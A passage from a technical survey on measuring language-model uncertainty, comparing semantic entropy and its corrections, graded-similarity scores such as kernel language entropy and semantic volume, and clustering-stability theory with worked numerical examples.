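| 5, 4, 1 | 0.943 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 4, 2, 2, 2 | 1.332 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| ten different answers | 2.303 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raw entropy and entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of groups rank a 5–5 split and a 4–2–2–2 split in opposite orders. Dividing removes most of the information about how many meanings there are, so a model whose answers split evenly between two meanings scores the same as one whose answers all differ in meaning. The divided score can also fall when disagreement increases. If one answer in a 5–5 split moves to a third meaning, the score drops from 1.00 to 0.86.

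Dividing by the logarithm of the number of answers is safer, because in a system that always samples ten answers the divisor is constant and the ranking can't change. Pishehvar and colleagues chose it to make scores comparable across different numbers of answers, but it doesn't quite achieve that. A model that is equally likely to express either of two meanings will typically split three answers 2–1, five answers 3–2 and ten answers 5–5. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.42 and 0.30, while the raw entropies are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.69. The raw entropy is more comparable in this case, and anyone who changes the number of answers has to reset any cutoff on the normalised score.

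### The number of answers

AUROC stops improving after a small number of answers. Karimi and colleagues measured 0.805 with four answers, 0.862 with seven, 0.883 with ten, 0.886 with thirteen and 0.887 with sixteen. Pishehvar and colleagues got 0.791 with three, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten, with differences of about 0.04 between repeated runs. In their tests with a large model about twelve times as expensive as the small one, routing with ten answers cost more than sending every question to the large model, while some settings with five answers cost less and were at least as accurate.

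The score performs poorly with very few answers partly because it has few possible values. Three answers allow only three sets of group sizes, five allow seven and ten allow 42, so with few answers, many questions get the same score.

The value of the score settles much more slowly than the ranking. If a model's answers have five equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 1.61 nats. A sample of ten answers misses at least one meaning 48% of the time, and the counting form averages only 1.38 nats. The bias is always downward. McCabe and colleagues note that the problem starts early when some meanings are more common than others. If the second meaning is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on, the rarest of five meanings appears less than once in ten answers on average.

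The score also varies by chance from run to run, even with perfect grouping and an unchanged configuration. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, its true entropy is 0.325. With ten samples, the score is 0 in 35% of runs, 0.325 in 39% and at least 0.500 in the remaining 26%.

### Correcting for meanings the sample missed

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution, which starts from the number of groups with only one member, $f_1$. Many singletons suggest that more meanings remain unseen. The estimated coverage, meaning the share of the model's probability that belongs to meanings already seen, is

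$$\hat C = 1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The Chao–Shen estimator uses this coverage to correct the entropy:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\hat C p_k \ln(\hat C p_k)}{1-(1-\hat C p_k)^n}$$

Multiplying each share $p_k$ by $\hat C$ leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the estimated chance that a meaning this common would appear at least once in $n$ answers, so dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings.

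McCabe and colleagues also propose a hybrid that estimates the total number of meanings as the larger of $K/\hat C$ and the Laplacian eigenvalue score described below. The hybrid then replaces $\hat C$ with the number of groups seen divided by this estimate. If every answer is in its own group, $\hat C$ is 0 and the hybrid uses the eigenvalue score alone.

To test the corrections, they compared estimates from ten answers with the probability-weighted entropy of 100 answers. The table shows the estimates' mean squared errors, averaged over five models.

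| Dataset | Counting form | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its errors are still large. On BioASQ, it reduces the typical error only from 1.3 (a mean squared error of 1.79) to 0.9. For comparison, the whole strict Berlin score is about 1.3.

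The experiment measures the error from using few answers, not errors in the grouping. If the entailment model splits paraphrases, the 100-answer reference contains the same false groups, so a correction that brings the score closer to the reference may move it further from the true entropy. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that wrong splits can raise the score and offset the bias their method corrects.

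The correction also makes some grouping errors distort the score more. When a wrong split leaves one answer on its own, the formula counts it as a rare meaning and raises the score to allow for others that were not sampled. The Chao–Shen correction raises the score from 0.325 to 0.53 for a 9–1 split, and from 0.64 to 1.00 for groups of 8, 1 and 1. A genuine rare answer can have the same effect. On each of three POTATO questions, Gemma-3-12B gave two meanings in 100 answers, and both happened to appear among the first ten. The hybrid estimate was about ten times too high.

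### Temperature

Temperature changes the distribution that answers are sampled from. If each answer is a single token, sampling at temperature $T$ replaces its probability $p_i$ with a value proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. Temperatures below 1 lower the entropy by an amount that depends on the question.

| Probabilities at temperature 1 | Entropy at 1 | Entropy at 0.5 | Entropy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
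| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 and six answers at 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

With a cutoff of 0.6, lowering the temperature to 0.5 moves the first question from withheld to accepted. The third question has the highest entropy at temperature 1 and the lowest at 0.5, so temperature can change the ranking as well as the values. Papers in this field use quite different temperatures, with Farquhar and colleagues sampling at 1, Pishehvar and colleagues at 0.7 and Karimi and colleagues at 0.3.

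*Generating with Confidence* (2023), which introduced the Laplacian eigenvalue score, repeats its experiments at a temperature of 0.5. It explains that answers vary less at lower temperatures, which makes uncertainty harder to estimate, and predicts that these methods will fail entirely at very low temperatures. Too much randomness also hurts performance. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.5 and 2.0 both lowered their score's AUROC on SQuAD.

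Small experiments may be unable to detect the effect of temperature. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracks entropy through the steps of a chain of reasoning and compares accuracy on chains where entropy falls at every step with accuracy on the rest. The gap was 23.1 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. With 300 problems per setting, each gap has a standard error of about six points, so the differences between temperatures could easily be noise.

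### Scores that use graded similarities

Scores that use graded similarities directly should avoid the sudden jumps that occur at a threshold. But they may not depend any less on arbitrary choices, since most of these formulas have their own settings.

**The Laplacian eigenvalue score** treats the answers as points in a network. In the version that McCabe and colleagues use, the link between two answers has a weight $w_{ij}$ equal to the average of the two entailment probabilities, one for each direction. With $W$ as the table of weights and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the score is

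$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_i), \qquad L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. If all similarities are 0 or 1 and the answers form clean groups, $L$ has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group and all the others are 1. The score is then simply the number of groups. With graded similarities, it becomes a fractional number of groups.

For two sets of five identical answers, with similarity $s$ between the sets, the formula gives $U = 2/(1+s)$. Because the formula has no threshold, $U$ falls only from 1.34 to 1.32 when $s$ rises from 0.49 to 0.51, whereas semantic entropy with a threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.693 to 0.

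A biased comparison model does just as much harm as before. In Hoche and colleagues' tests, sentence-encoder similarity averaged 0.91 for contradictory pairs and 0.36 for equivalent ones. The formula turns these averages into scores of 1.05 and 1.47, so it wrongly rates the equivalent answers as more uncertain. The score also ignores group sizes when the groups are clearly separate. A 9–1 split and a 5–5 split both score 2, so one misjudged answer can raise the score as much as an even split.

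**Kernel language entropy** also starts from a network but adds a setting for how far similarity spreads through it. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) defines the score as the von Neumann entropy of a table of similarities, which is the Shannon entropy of the table's eigenvalues. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) sets out the usual steps:

$$L = D - W, \qquad K_t = e^{-tL}, \qquad \text{KLE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i\ln\mu_i$$

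The $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_t$, rescaled to add up to 1. $K_t$ is called a heat kernel because it describes how heat would spread along the links in time $t$. At $t = 0$ nothing has spread, and the score is $\ln n$ for any set of answers. As $t$ grows, even weakly linked answers come to count as similar.

McCabe and colleagues score each direction of a pair 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, then add the two scores to get the pair's weight. They use the recommended default of $t = 0.3$. The table applies these rules to four invented sets of ten answers.

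| Ten answers | Semantic entropy, strict rule | KLE, $t=0.15$ | KLE, $t=0.3$ | KLE, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equivalent | 0 | 1.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Five long and five short; only the long imply the short | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Five against five, contradictory | 0.69 | 2.04 | 1.37 | 0.70 |
| All neutral towards each other | 2.30 | 2.10 | 1.30 | 0.00 |

At the default setting, the score is much lower for a difference in detail (0.31) than for a contradiction (1.37). Semantic entropy gives both 0.69, because strict grouping cannot make this useful distinction. This may partly explain why the score did better than semantic entropy with the same entailment model in Hoche and colleagues' experiments.

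But the score is very sensitive to $t$. Ten mutually neutral answers rank above the contradictory split at $t = 0.15$ and below it at 0.3, and at $t = 1$ they look perfectly consistent. Halving every weight has the same effect as halving $t$. Averaging the two directions, as the eigenvalue score does, halves the weights, so a developer who does this and keeps $t = 0.3$ will get the results in the 0.15 column, where unanimous answers score 1.30. The score also depends on the number of answers, since five equivalent answers score 0.68 at the default and ten score 0.15.

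The rescaling method is also a choice. A program can divide the matrix by the sum of its diagonal, or rescale the rows and columns so that every diagonal entry is $1/n$. The eigenvalues add up to 1 either way, but the results can differ. When nine answers fall in one group, the tenth contradicts them, and $t$ is large, the first method gives 0.693 and the second gives 0.325.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies the heat kernel to the tokens a model might choose at one position, linking those that do not contradict each other. It states that the entropy of a fully linked set is close to zero at "any non-negligible value" of the time setting. But for ten items with links of weight 1, the entropy is still 1.30 at a setting of 0.3, so the setting has to be considerably larger to bring the entropy close to zero.

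**Nearest-neighbour entropy**, the score that Nguyen and colleagues propose, needs no eigenvalues:

$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{S_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

An answer with many close neighbours has a large inner sum and lowers the score. The settings are the similarity measure $S$ and the scale $\tau$. Nguyen and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 0.1 to 100, and the average AUROC on question answering changed by at most 0.006. Changing the similarity measure had a much larger effect. On summaries graded with BERTScore, their measure of how well the score identifies poor outputs was 0.56 with embeddings, 0.57 with entailment and 0.64 with word overlap.

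The score's insensitivity to $\tau$ comes partly from the formula. For similarities between 0 and 1, the exponential is nearly linear once $\tau$ is well above 1, so the score ranks questions almost exactly by average similarity at both $\tau = 10$ and $\tau = 100$. When $\tau$ is close to 0, each answer's similarity to itself dominates the inner sum. If similarity is measured by word overlap, the score then approaches the entropy over exact strings, apart from a constant. The experiment therefore compared roughly average word overlap with roughly exact matching, on answers that the models had to keep as brief as possible. These two measures may differ more when answers are full sentences.

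The scale of this score also depends on the number of answers. At $\tau = 1$, ten answers score between −3.30 (all identical) and −2.46 (no words in common). Five identical answers score −2.61, which would indicate strong disagreement among ten answers.

**Evidential semantic entropy** keeps the groups but changes how the weight is distributed. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the probability-weighted form ignores how much probability the model puts on answers outside the sample. Suppose a model is asked for which monarch's coronation William Walton wrote a march, and the probabilities of five sampled answers add up to 0.8. Halving each probability would raise the probability outside the sample from 0.2 to 0.6, but semantic entropy would stay at 1.55 bits (the paper prints 2) because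 it divides the probabilities by their total.

Their method assigns the probability that the sample doesn't cover to the set of all possible meanings. It assigns the probability of a vague answer to the set of meanings that answer could have, so the probability of "Queen Elizabeth" goes to a set with two members, Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The method then divides each set's probability equally among its members and computes the entropy. The result is 1.83 bits when the sample covers 0.8 of the probability and 2.20 bits when it covers 0.4.

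This can expose some confident errors. When asked who created Sergeant Cuff, Falcon-40B-Instruct named Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. All the sampled answers fell into one group, so semantic entropy was 0. The new score was 0.47, because 20% of the probability lay outside the sample. The new score was 0.28 for a question the model answered correctly, with 10% of the probability outside the sample.

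Across 40 combinations of model and dataset, with five answers per question, the method beat every baseline significantly more often than it lost. Most of the gains were small. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832, each with a margin of error above 0.02. On two of the four datasets, the missing probability alone, without any grouping, predicted the same model's errors slightly better.

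The method still groups by entailment, so a wrong split adds a false meaning. It also needs the model's token probabilities and works only for short answers, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge. Each long sentence has a tiny probability, so nearly all the probability lies outside the sample, and the method spreads it evenly over the possible meanings. The score then depends almost entirely on the number of groups. In one of the paper's examples, 99.8% of the probability is outside the sample and the score is 2.58 bits, or log₂ 6, the score for six equally likely meanings.

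**Semantic volume** goes furthest in avoiding groups. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, place the embeddings of the answers side by side in a matrix $V$, after reducing their number of dimensions, and compute

$$\ln\det\left(V^{\top}V+\epsilon I\right), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-10}$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape the vectors span, so it is large when the answers' vectors point in different directions. If two answers are identical, the volume is 0 and its logarithm is negative infinity, which is why the formula includes $\epsilon$. Li and colleagues argue that $\epsilon$ does not affect the measurement because it is negligible next to the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

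A determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, though, and each duplicate answer contributes an eigenvalue of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, each duplicate lowers the logarithm by about 23. Ignoring the reduction of dimensions, ten copies of "Paris" score −205. Replacing one copy with "It's Paris", at a cosine similarity of 0.9, raises the score by 21.3, and replacing it with "London", at 0.5, raises it by 22.6, so the change in wording matters almost as much as the change in meaning. When answers are short and often repeat exactly, this score mostly counts different strings, and the arbitrary constant $\epsilon$ sets how much each one adds.

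### Two rankings of the same formulas

McCabe and colleagues compared eleven scores (ten, according to a figure caption) on sentence-length answers from five models on three datasets. They simulated matches between the scores, allowing for the uncertainty in each AUROC, and used a statistical model for ranking players to compute a 95% interval for each score's rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested seven scores, each the same as or closely related to one of these, on brief answers from six models. The last column averages the AUROC results from Nguyen and colleagues.

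| Score | Rank interval, McCabe and colleagues | Mean AUROC, Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenvalue score | 1–3 | 0.787 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 1–3 | 0.785 |
| Number of meanings, hybrid estimate | 1–4 | – |
| Entropy without grouping | 3–4 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy, hybrid correction | 4–5 | – |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | 6 | 0.820 |
| Number of groups | 7–11 | 0.793 |
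| Number of meanings, from coverage | 7–11 | – |
| Semantic entropy, counting form | 7–11 | 0.795 |
| Semantic entropy, Chao–Shen correction | 7–11 | – |
| Semantic entropy, probability-weighted | 7–11 | 0.795 |

The Chao–Shen correction made the entropy estimate more accurate, but the corrected form did not clearly rank above the uncorrected one. The hybrid improved both accuracy and rank, but it also uses graded similarities through the eigenvalue score, so better coverage may not fully explain the improvement.

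The two papers rank most of their shared scores differently. Nearest-neighbour entropy comes first in one and sixth in the other. The eigenvalue and kernel scores lead one ranking and fall slightly behind ordinary semantic entropy in the other. Entropy without grouping beats semantic entropy in the first ranking and comes last in the second.

Differences in grading may explain part of this. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference, and their own score measures word overlap between answers. McCabe and colleagues used a language model as the grader. Answer length also differs, and full sentences give a strict entailment rule more chances to put paraphrases in separate groups, which would hurt scores based on hard groups.

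The rank intervals are probably too narrow as well. McCabe and colleagues simulated 100 matches per pair of scores for each model and dataset, all from the same measured AUROC values. Simulating more matches would narrow the intervals without adding any data. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, five of the seven scores are within 0.01 of each other, so a small change in the grader or the prompt could reorder them.

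## What the theory of clustering stability shows

Ten sampled answers have no labels showing which of them belong together, and different comparison models, thresholds and algorithms group them differently. Statisticians face the same problem with every kind of data, and many use reproducibility in place of labels. If a method finds the same groups in one sample after another, the groups seem likely to be real. But theorists found in the 2000s that a method can reproduce wrong groups as reliably as right ones.

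### How to measure instability

As von Luxburg explains in *Clustering stability* (2010), a survey of this work, the instability of a clustering algorithm is the expected distance between the partitions it produces on two samples from the same source:

$$\text{Instab}(K,n)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[d\bigl(\mathcal{C}_K(S_n),\,\mathcal{C}_K(S'_n)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $S_n$ and $S'_n$ are independent samples of $n$ items, $\mathcal{C}_K(S_n)$ is the algorithm's partition of a sample into $K$ groups, and $d$ is a distance between partitions. A convenient choice for $d$ is the minimal matching distance:

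$$d_{\text{MM}}=1-\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\bigl|\{\,i : a_i=\pi(b_i)\,\}\bigr|$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the groups of item $i$ in the two partitions, and the vertical bars count the items for which they match. The names of the groups are arbitrary, so the formula uses the renaming $\pi$ that gives the most matches. The result is the share of items that would have to change groups to turn one partition into the other. For the ten Berlin answers, the distance from the grouping by year (8 and 2) is 0.4 to the groups of 4, 4 and 2, and 0.2 to a single group of ten. Although the first distance is twice the second, semantic entropy changes by about the same amount (0.55 and 0.50), so the distance is only a rough guide to the effect on the uncertainty score.

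Two samples usually contain different items, so their partitions are hard to compare directly. One can compare only the items that both samples contain, or extend each partition to the other sample's items, for example by assigning each new item to the group with the nearest centre.

Analysts with only one dataset can't draw fresh samples, so they imitate them. Von Luxburg gives the general procedure for choosing the number of groups $k$:

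1. Make several altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding noise.
2. Cluster every copy into $k$ groups.
3. Compute the distance between every two of the resulting partitions and take the mean.
4. Repeat this for each candidate $k$ and choose the one with the lowest mean distance.

Measured instability depends on how much the data are altered. A very small subsample may destroy the groups, while a nearly complete one gives the same result every time, whatever the data look like. Instability also tends to grow with $k$ even when the data contain no groups, so many analysts divide it by the instability of reference data without groups. Von Luxburg knew of no convincing study that compared these variants, and reported that in her experience dividing in this way often made no difference.

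### Why stability looked like a test of correctness

Suppose the data form four round clouds at the corners of a square. An algorithm that has to make two groups can cut the square horizontally or vertically, depending on random variation in the sample. With five groups, it has to split one of the clouds, and which one it splits also depends on the sample. It returns the same partition every time only when it makes four groups. In this example, the most stable number of groups is the correct one.

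The approach is attractive because it works with any clustering algorithm and doesn't require anyone to define a good group first. But the argument from the example fails without the square's symmetry.

### Stable partitions with the wrong number of groups

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), studied algorithms that minimise an objective function. The best known is K-means, which represents each group by a centre $c_k$ and tries to minimise the average squared distance from each item to its nearest centre:

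$$Q_K(c_1,\ldots,c_K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\lVert X_i-c_k\rVert^2$$

An idealised clustering algorithm that always finds the best possible centres becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows, provided the objective has a single best solution for the distribution the data are drawn from. This holds whether or not $K$ is the right number of groups.

With a large enough sample, the algorithm's partition is within a small distance $\eta$ of the one best partition, except with a small probability $\delta$. The proof then uses the triangle inequality to show that the expected distance between the partitions from two samples of this size is at most $2(\eta+\delta)$, which shrinks towards zero as the samples grow.

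Stability has little to do with whether the data contain real groups. Points spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 form no groups, but K-means is stable on them for every $K$ because there is a unique best solution, which divides the interval into $K$ equal pieces.

In a second example, points are spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With $K=3$, the algorithm has to split one of the intervals, and either choice is equally good. Two large samples lead to different choices half the time, and the partitions are then 0.5 apart, so the instability settles at 0.25. If one interval has slightly more weight than the other, splitting the heavier one becomes the unique best solution, and the instability falls to zero even though three is still the wrong number of clusters. The instability of 0.25 therefore depends on perfect symmetry, which real data rarely have.

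Ben-David and colleagues proved similar results for two versions of spectral clustering, the method that Liu proposed for sampled answers. They also point out that an algorithm that always returns one group is stable on any data. A very loose similarity threshold has nearly the same effect, giving a highly reproducible score of 0 however much the answers disagree.

They concluded that stability does not show whether the number of groups is valid, and that its successes in practice are exceptions. However, the theorem assumes samples of unlimited size and an algorithm that never gets stuck in a poor solution. Later work relaxed each assumption.

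### How quickly the instability shrinks

The instabilities for two choices of $K$, the number of groups, can differ at every sample size even if both approach zero. Shamir and Tishby showed in *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering* (2008) that the instability of idealised K-means shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, with a constant that depends on $K$. Multiplying the instability by $\sqrt{n}$ therefore gives a quantity that does not vanish and can distinguish one choice of $K$ from another.

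The $\sqrt{n}$ arises because each centre is an average, and averages of $n$ items vary between samples by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the centres move, the boundaries between groups move too. Items between the old and new boundaries change groups, so their number depends on how far the boundaries move and how densely the items lie there.

For the evenly filled interval, this calculation gives an instability of about $0.33/\sqrt{n}$ with two groups and $0.94/\sqrt{n}$ with three. These values are 0.033 and 0.094 at 100 points, and 0.0033 and 0.0094 at 10,000 points. The ratio stays at 2.9, so a large enough experiment can always detect that two groups are more stable than three, even though neither is the correct number of groups for these data. Three groups are less stable because they have two boundaries instead of one and because each boundary moves more.

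Shamir and Tishby also bounded the chance that a simple experiment picks the less stable of two candidates. If $R$ is the ratio of the two scaled instabilities and is greater than 3, then for large samples this chance is at most

$$\frac{0.3+3\log R}{R}$$

That is 0.72 when the ratio is 10 and 0.14 when it is 100, so the guarantee is weak unless the two candidates are very different. They stress that the guarantee is about finding the most stable model, which may not be good in any other sense.

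In simulations, they drew points from three bell-shaped clouds on a line. Three groups were the most stable choice when the clouds were well apart, but two groups eventually became more stable as the clouds moved closer together. Two groups were also the most stable choice when all three clouds were separate but one lay farther away than the others. Stability can therefore favour the coarser level when groups are nested. Dates are also nested, with days inside months and months inside years, and stability does not show which level a user needs.

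Their last result shows that, without further assumptions about the data, no sample size is large enough to guarantee that the limit applies. For any sample size, there is a source of data for which K-means with three groups is perfectly stable in the limit, but at that size or some larger one, the clusterings from two samples still disagree about more than a quarter of all pairs of items at least a third of the time.

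### Items near a boundary

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) approached the same question through the boundaries themselves. Let $B$ be the boundaries of the best partition, and suppose that the boundaries found from a sample lie within a distance $\gamma$ of $B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Von Luxburg states the bound as

$$\text{Instab}(K,n)\le 2\delta+P\bigl(T_\gamma(B)\bigr)$$

where $P(T_\gamma(B))$ is the probability that an item falls inside a tube of width $\gamma$ around the boundaries. Only items inside the tube can change groups when the boundaries move this little. High instability is therefore a sign that many items lie close to a boundary, which usually means that the boundary cuts through a real group.

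A clustering can be stable even when its boundary runs through a crowded region, as examples constructed by Ben-David and von Luxburg show. In these examples the centres vary from sample to sample only in directions parallel to the boundary, so the boundary hardly moves. Von Luxburg regards such cases as artificial and expects, without a proof, that stable partitions will have sparsely populated boundaries in most practical situations.

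If she is right, stability can detect when a partition has too many groups. At least one boundary then has to cut through a real group, where items are dense, so the partition tends to be unstable. A partition with too few groups tends to be stable, because all its boundaries can still run through the empty space between real groups. Stability is therefore some evidence against splitting too finely, but little evidence against wrong merges, which are the more dangerous error for an uncertainty score.

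### K-means as people run it

In practice, K-means starts from randomly chosen centres. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It often stops at a solution that no small step can improve but that is not the best overall. Different starting centres can therefore give very different partitions of the same data. Von Luxburg calls this jumping, as opposed to jittering, in which a cluster boundary shifts slightly from one sample to another.

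She describes a result for two well-separated bell-shaped clouds on a line, assuming a starting method that places at least one centre in each cloud with high probability. With $K=2$, each centre stays in its cloud and the outcome is stable. With $K=3$, one cloud receives two starting centres and keeps them, so the algorithm splits that cloud. Each cloud is split about half the time. The actual algorithm is therefore unstable when $K$ is too large, even where the idealised version would be stable.

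When $K$ is too small, the clustering can be stable or unstable. Von Luxburg places three clouds at $(-5,-7)$, $(-5,7)$ and $(5,7)$ and runs K-means with $K=2$. When the clouds have equal weight, K-means nearly always merges the top two. When the top right cloud has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, it sometimes merges the top two and sometimes the left two, probably because the two solutions are then closer in average squared distance. With equal weights, merging the top two clouds adds 16.7 to that distance and merging the left two adds 32.7. With unequal weights, the increases are 15.0 and 19.6.

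Von Luxburg considers jumping the more important source of instability in practice and is cautiously optimistic about using it to choose $K$. In *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) disagree with her about jumping, because people usually choose the starting centres carefully, run K-means many times and keep the best result, which removes most of it. They note that resampling a reasonably large dataset then gives almost the same partition every time, for any $K$. Instead of resampling, they add noise to the items. They require a good partition to be stable and to contain no group that has a stable partition of its own. The second requirement is meant to catch groups that were wrongly merged.

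Stability was supposed to make choosing a similarity threshold unnecessary, but Mourer and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of noise works like a distance threshold below which two items count as similar. They reduce the problem by using a range of noise levels, much as one can average semantic entropy over a range of similarity thresholds, but someone still has to choose where the range ends. Their second requirement would also be hard to apply to sampled answers, because a group of two or three answers is too small to cluster again.

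### Three properties that no method can combine

Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that some of these choices are unavoidable. He considered any method that takes the distances between items and returns one partition, and listed three properties that such a method might be expected to have:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
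- **Richness:** every possible partition is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** moving items closer together within groups and farther apart between groups does not change the partition.

No clustering method has all three properties. With only two items, scale invariance and richness conflict because rescaling can turn the single distance between the items into any other. A scale-invariant method must therefore either always join the items or always separate them, but richness requires that both results be possible.

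With more items, the proof compares a coarse partition with a finer one that splits some of its groups. Under consistency, a method that can return a given partition must return it whenever the groups are tight enough and far enough apart. The items can be arranged so that distances are tiny within fine groups, moderate between fine groups in the same coarse group, and long between coarse groups. At one scale, the moderate distances are short enough that the method must return the coarse partition, while at a larger scale they are long enough that it must return the fine one. But scale invariance requires the same result at both scales.

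Single linkage, which joins groups through their closest pair of items, can have any two of the properties, depending on when it stops. It lacks richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, and scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance threshold. In the Berlin example, a similarity threshold of 0.80 (a cosine distance of 0.20) gives groups of 8 and 2. Doubling every distance while keeping the threshold gives groups of 4, 4 and 2.

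If the algorithm stops merging at a fraction of the largest distance, it violates consistency. The largest distance between Berlin answers is 0.40, so a fraction of one quarter sets the threshold at 0.10 and gives groups of 4, 4 and 2. If the "1990" answers were instead 0.80 from all the others, the threshold would rise to 0.20. "1989" would then join "November 1989", at a distance of 0.18, although neither answer had changed.

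For sampled answers, scale invariance is the right property to give up. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should be grouped together, while "Paris" and "London" should be in separate groups, but a scale-invariant method treats both pairs alike because it ignores absolute distance. The k-medoids method in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* has this fault when it chooses the number of groups by an index that depends only on ratios of distances. A fixed distance threshold can distinguish the two pairs, but only if it suits the scale of the encoder's distances.

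Other researchers doubt that consistency is a reasonable demand. The 2018 paper *Clustering Redemption* describes a group that turns into two tight subgroups as some of its items move closer together. Reporting one more group than before would be natural, but it would violate consistency.

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), argue that Kleinberg's impossibility result is largely an artefact of his formalism. They replace the method that returns one partition with a measure that assigns a quality to every partition. Tightening a partition's groups and moving them apart must not lower its quality, but another partition's quality may rise more and overtake it. Versions of the three principles are compatible in this form. This removes the contradiction but doesn't determine which measure to use, so a developer who needs one partition to compute an uncertainty score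 still has to choose a measure.

### A stable tree and an unstable cut

Repeated merging produces a tree that records the distance at which each pair of items first shares a group. Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli proved in 2010 that this tree is stable for single linkage. If no distance between items changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no merging distance changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Single linkage joins two items at a given threshold if they are connected by a chain of steps, none longer than the threshold. The merging distance, the lowest threshold at which the two items join, is therefore the smallest longest step among all chains connecting them. If the length of every step changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the longest step in each chain changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the merging distance.

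Cutting the tree at one distance produces a partition, which lacks the tree's stability. The merges in the Berlin tree occur at 0.07, 0.18 and 0.22, so a cut at 0.20 groups the answers by year. If the distance between "1989" and "November 1989" grew from 0.18 to 0.21, the tree would change by only 0.03. But that merge would now lie above the cut, leaving groups of 4, 4 and 2 answers and raising semantic entropy from 0.50 to 1.05. Keeping the whole tree would avoid this jump, but semantic entropy can't be calculated without a partition.

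Under average and complete linkage, even the tree is unstable. Suppose answers A and B are 0.10 apart, B and C are 0.11 apart, and A and C are 0.30 apart. Complete linkage merges A with B at 0.10 and adds C at 0.30. If the first two distances are swapped, it merges B with C first and adds A at 0.30. A and B now merge at 0.30 instead of 0.10, although no distance between answers has changed by more than 0.01. The same swap moves their merge from 0.10 to about 0.21 under average linkage, and only to 0.11 under single linkage. Average linkage is still the safer default for sampled answers because single linkage merges contradictory answers easily, but average linkage is more sensitive to small changes when two similarities are nearly equal.

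Carlsson and Mémoli's result also concerns small changes in distance, but leaving out one answer can be a large change. Without "November 1989", the distance at which "1989" and "9 November 1989" merge rises from 0.18 to 0.26. A model that answers "November 1989" a tenth of the time will omit it from about 35% of samples of ten answers.

### Ten answers grouped by a threshold

The definition of instability fits sampled answers well because the theory assumes independent draws from one source, and repeated runs of a model on the same question meet that assumption. A developer can also draw ten new answers instead of subsampling the existing ones. Two random subsamples of eight from the same ten answers share at least six, so comparing them would make the groups look more stable than they are.

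In the Berlin example, suppose the model gives "1989" with probability 0.4, "9 November 1989" with 0.3, "1990" with 0.2 and "November 1989" with 0.1. A program draws two samples of ten answers and groups each sample by single linkage. To make the two partitions comparable, the program adds any answer missing from a sample to the group of the most similar answer in that sample if their similarity is above the threshold, and otherwise gives it its own group. The distance between the partitions weights each answer by its probability.

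| Similarity threshold | Usual groups, as shares of probability | Instability with ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | below 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.8, 0.2 in 65% of samples; 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 in nearly all others | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | below 0.01 |

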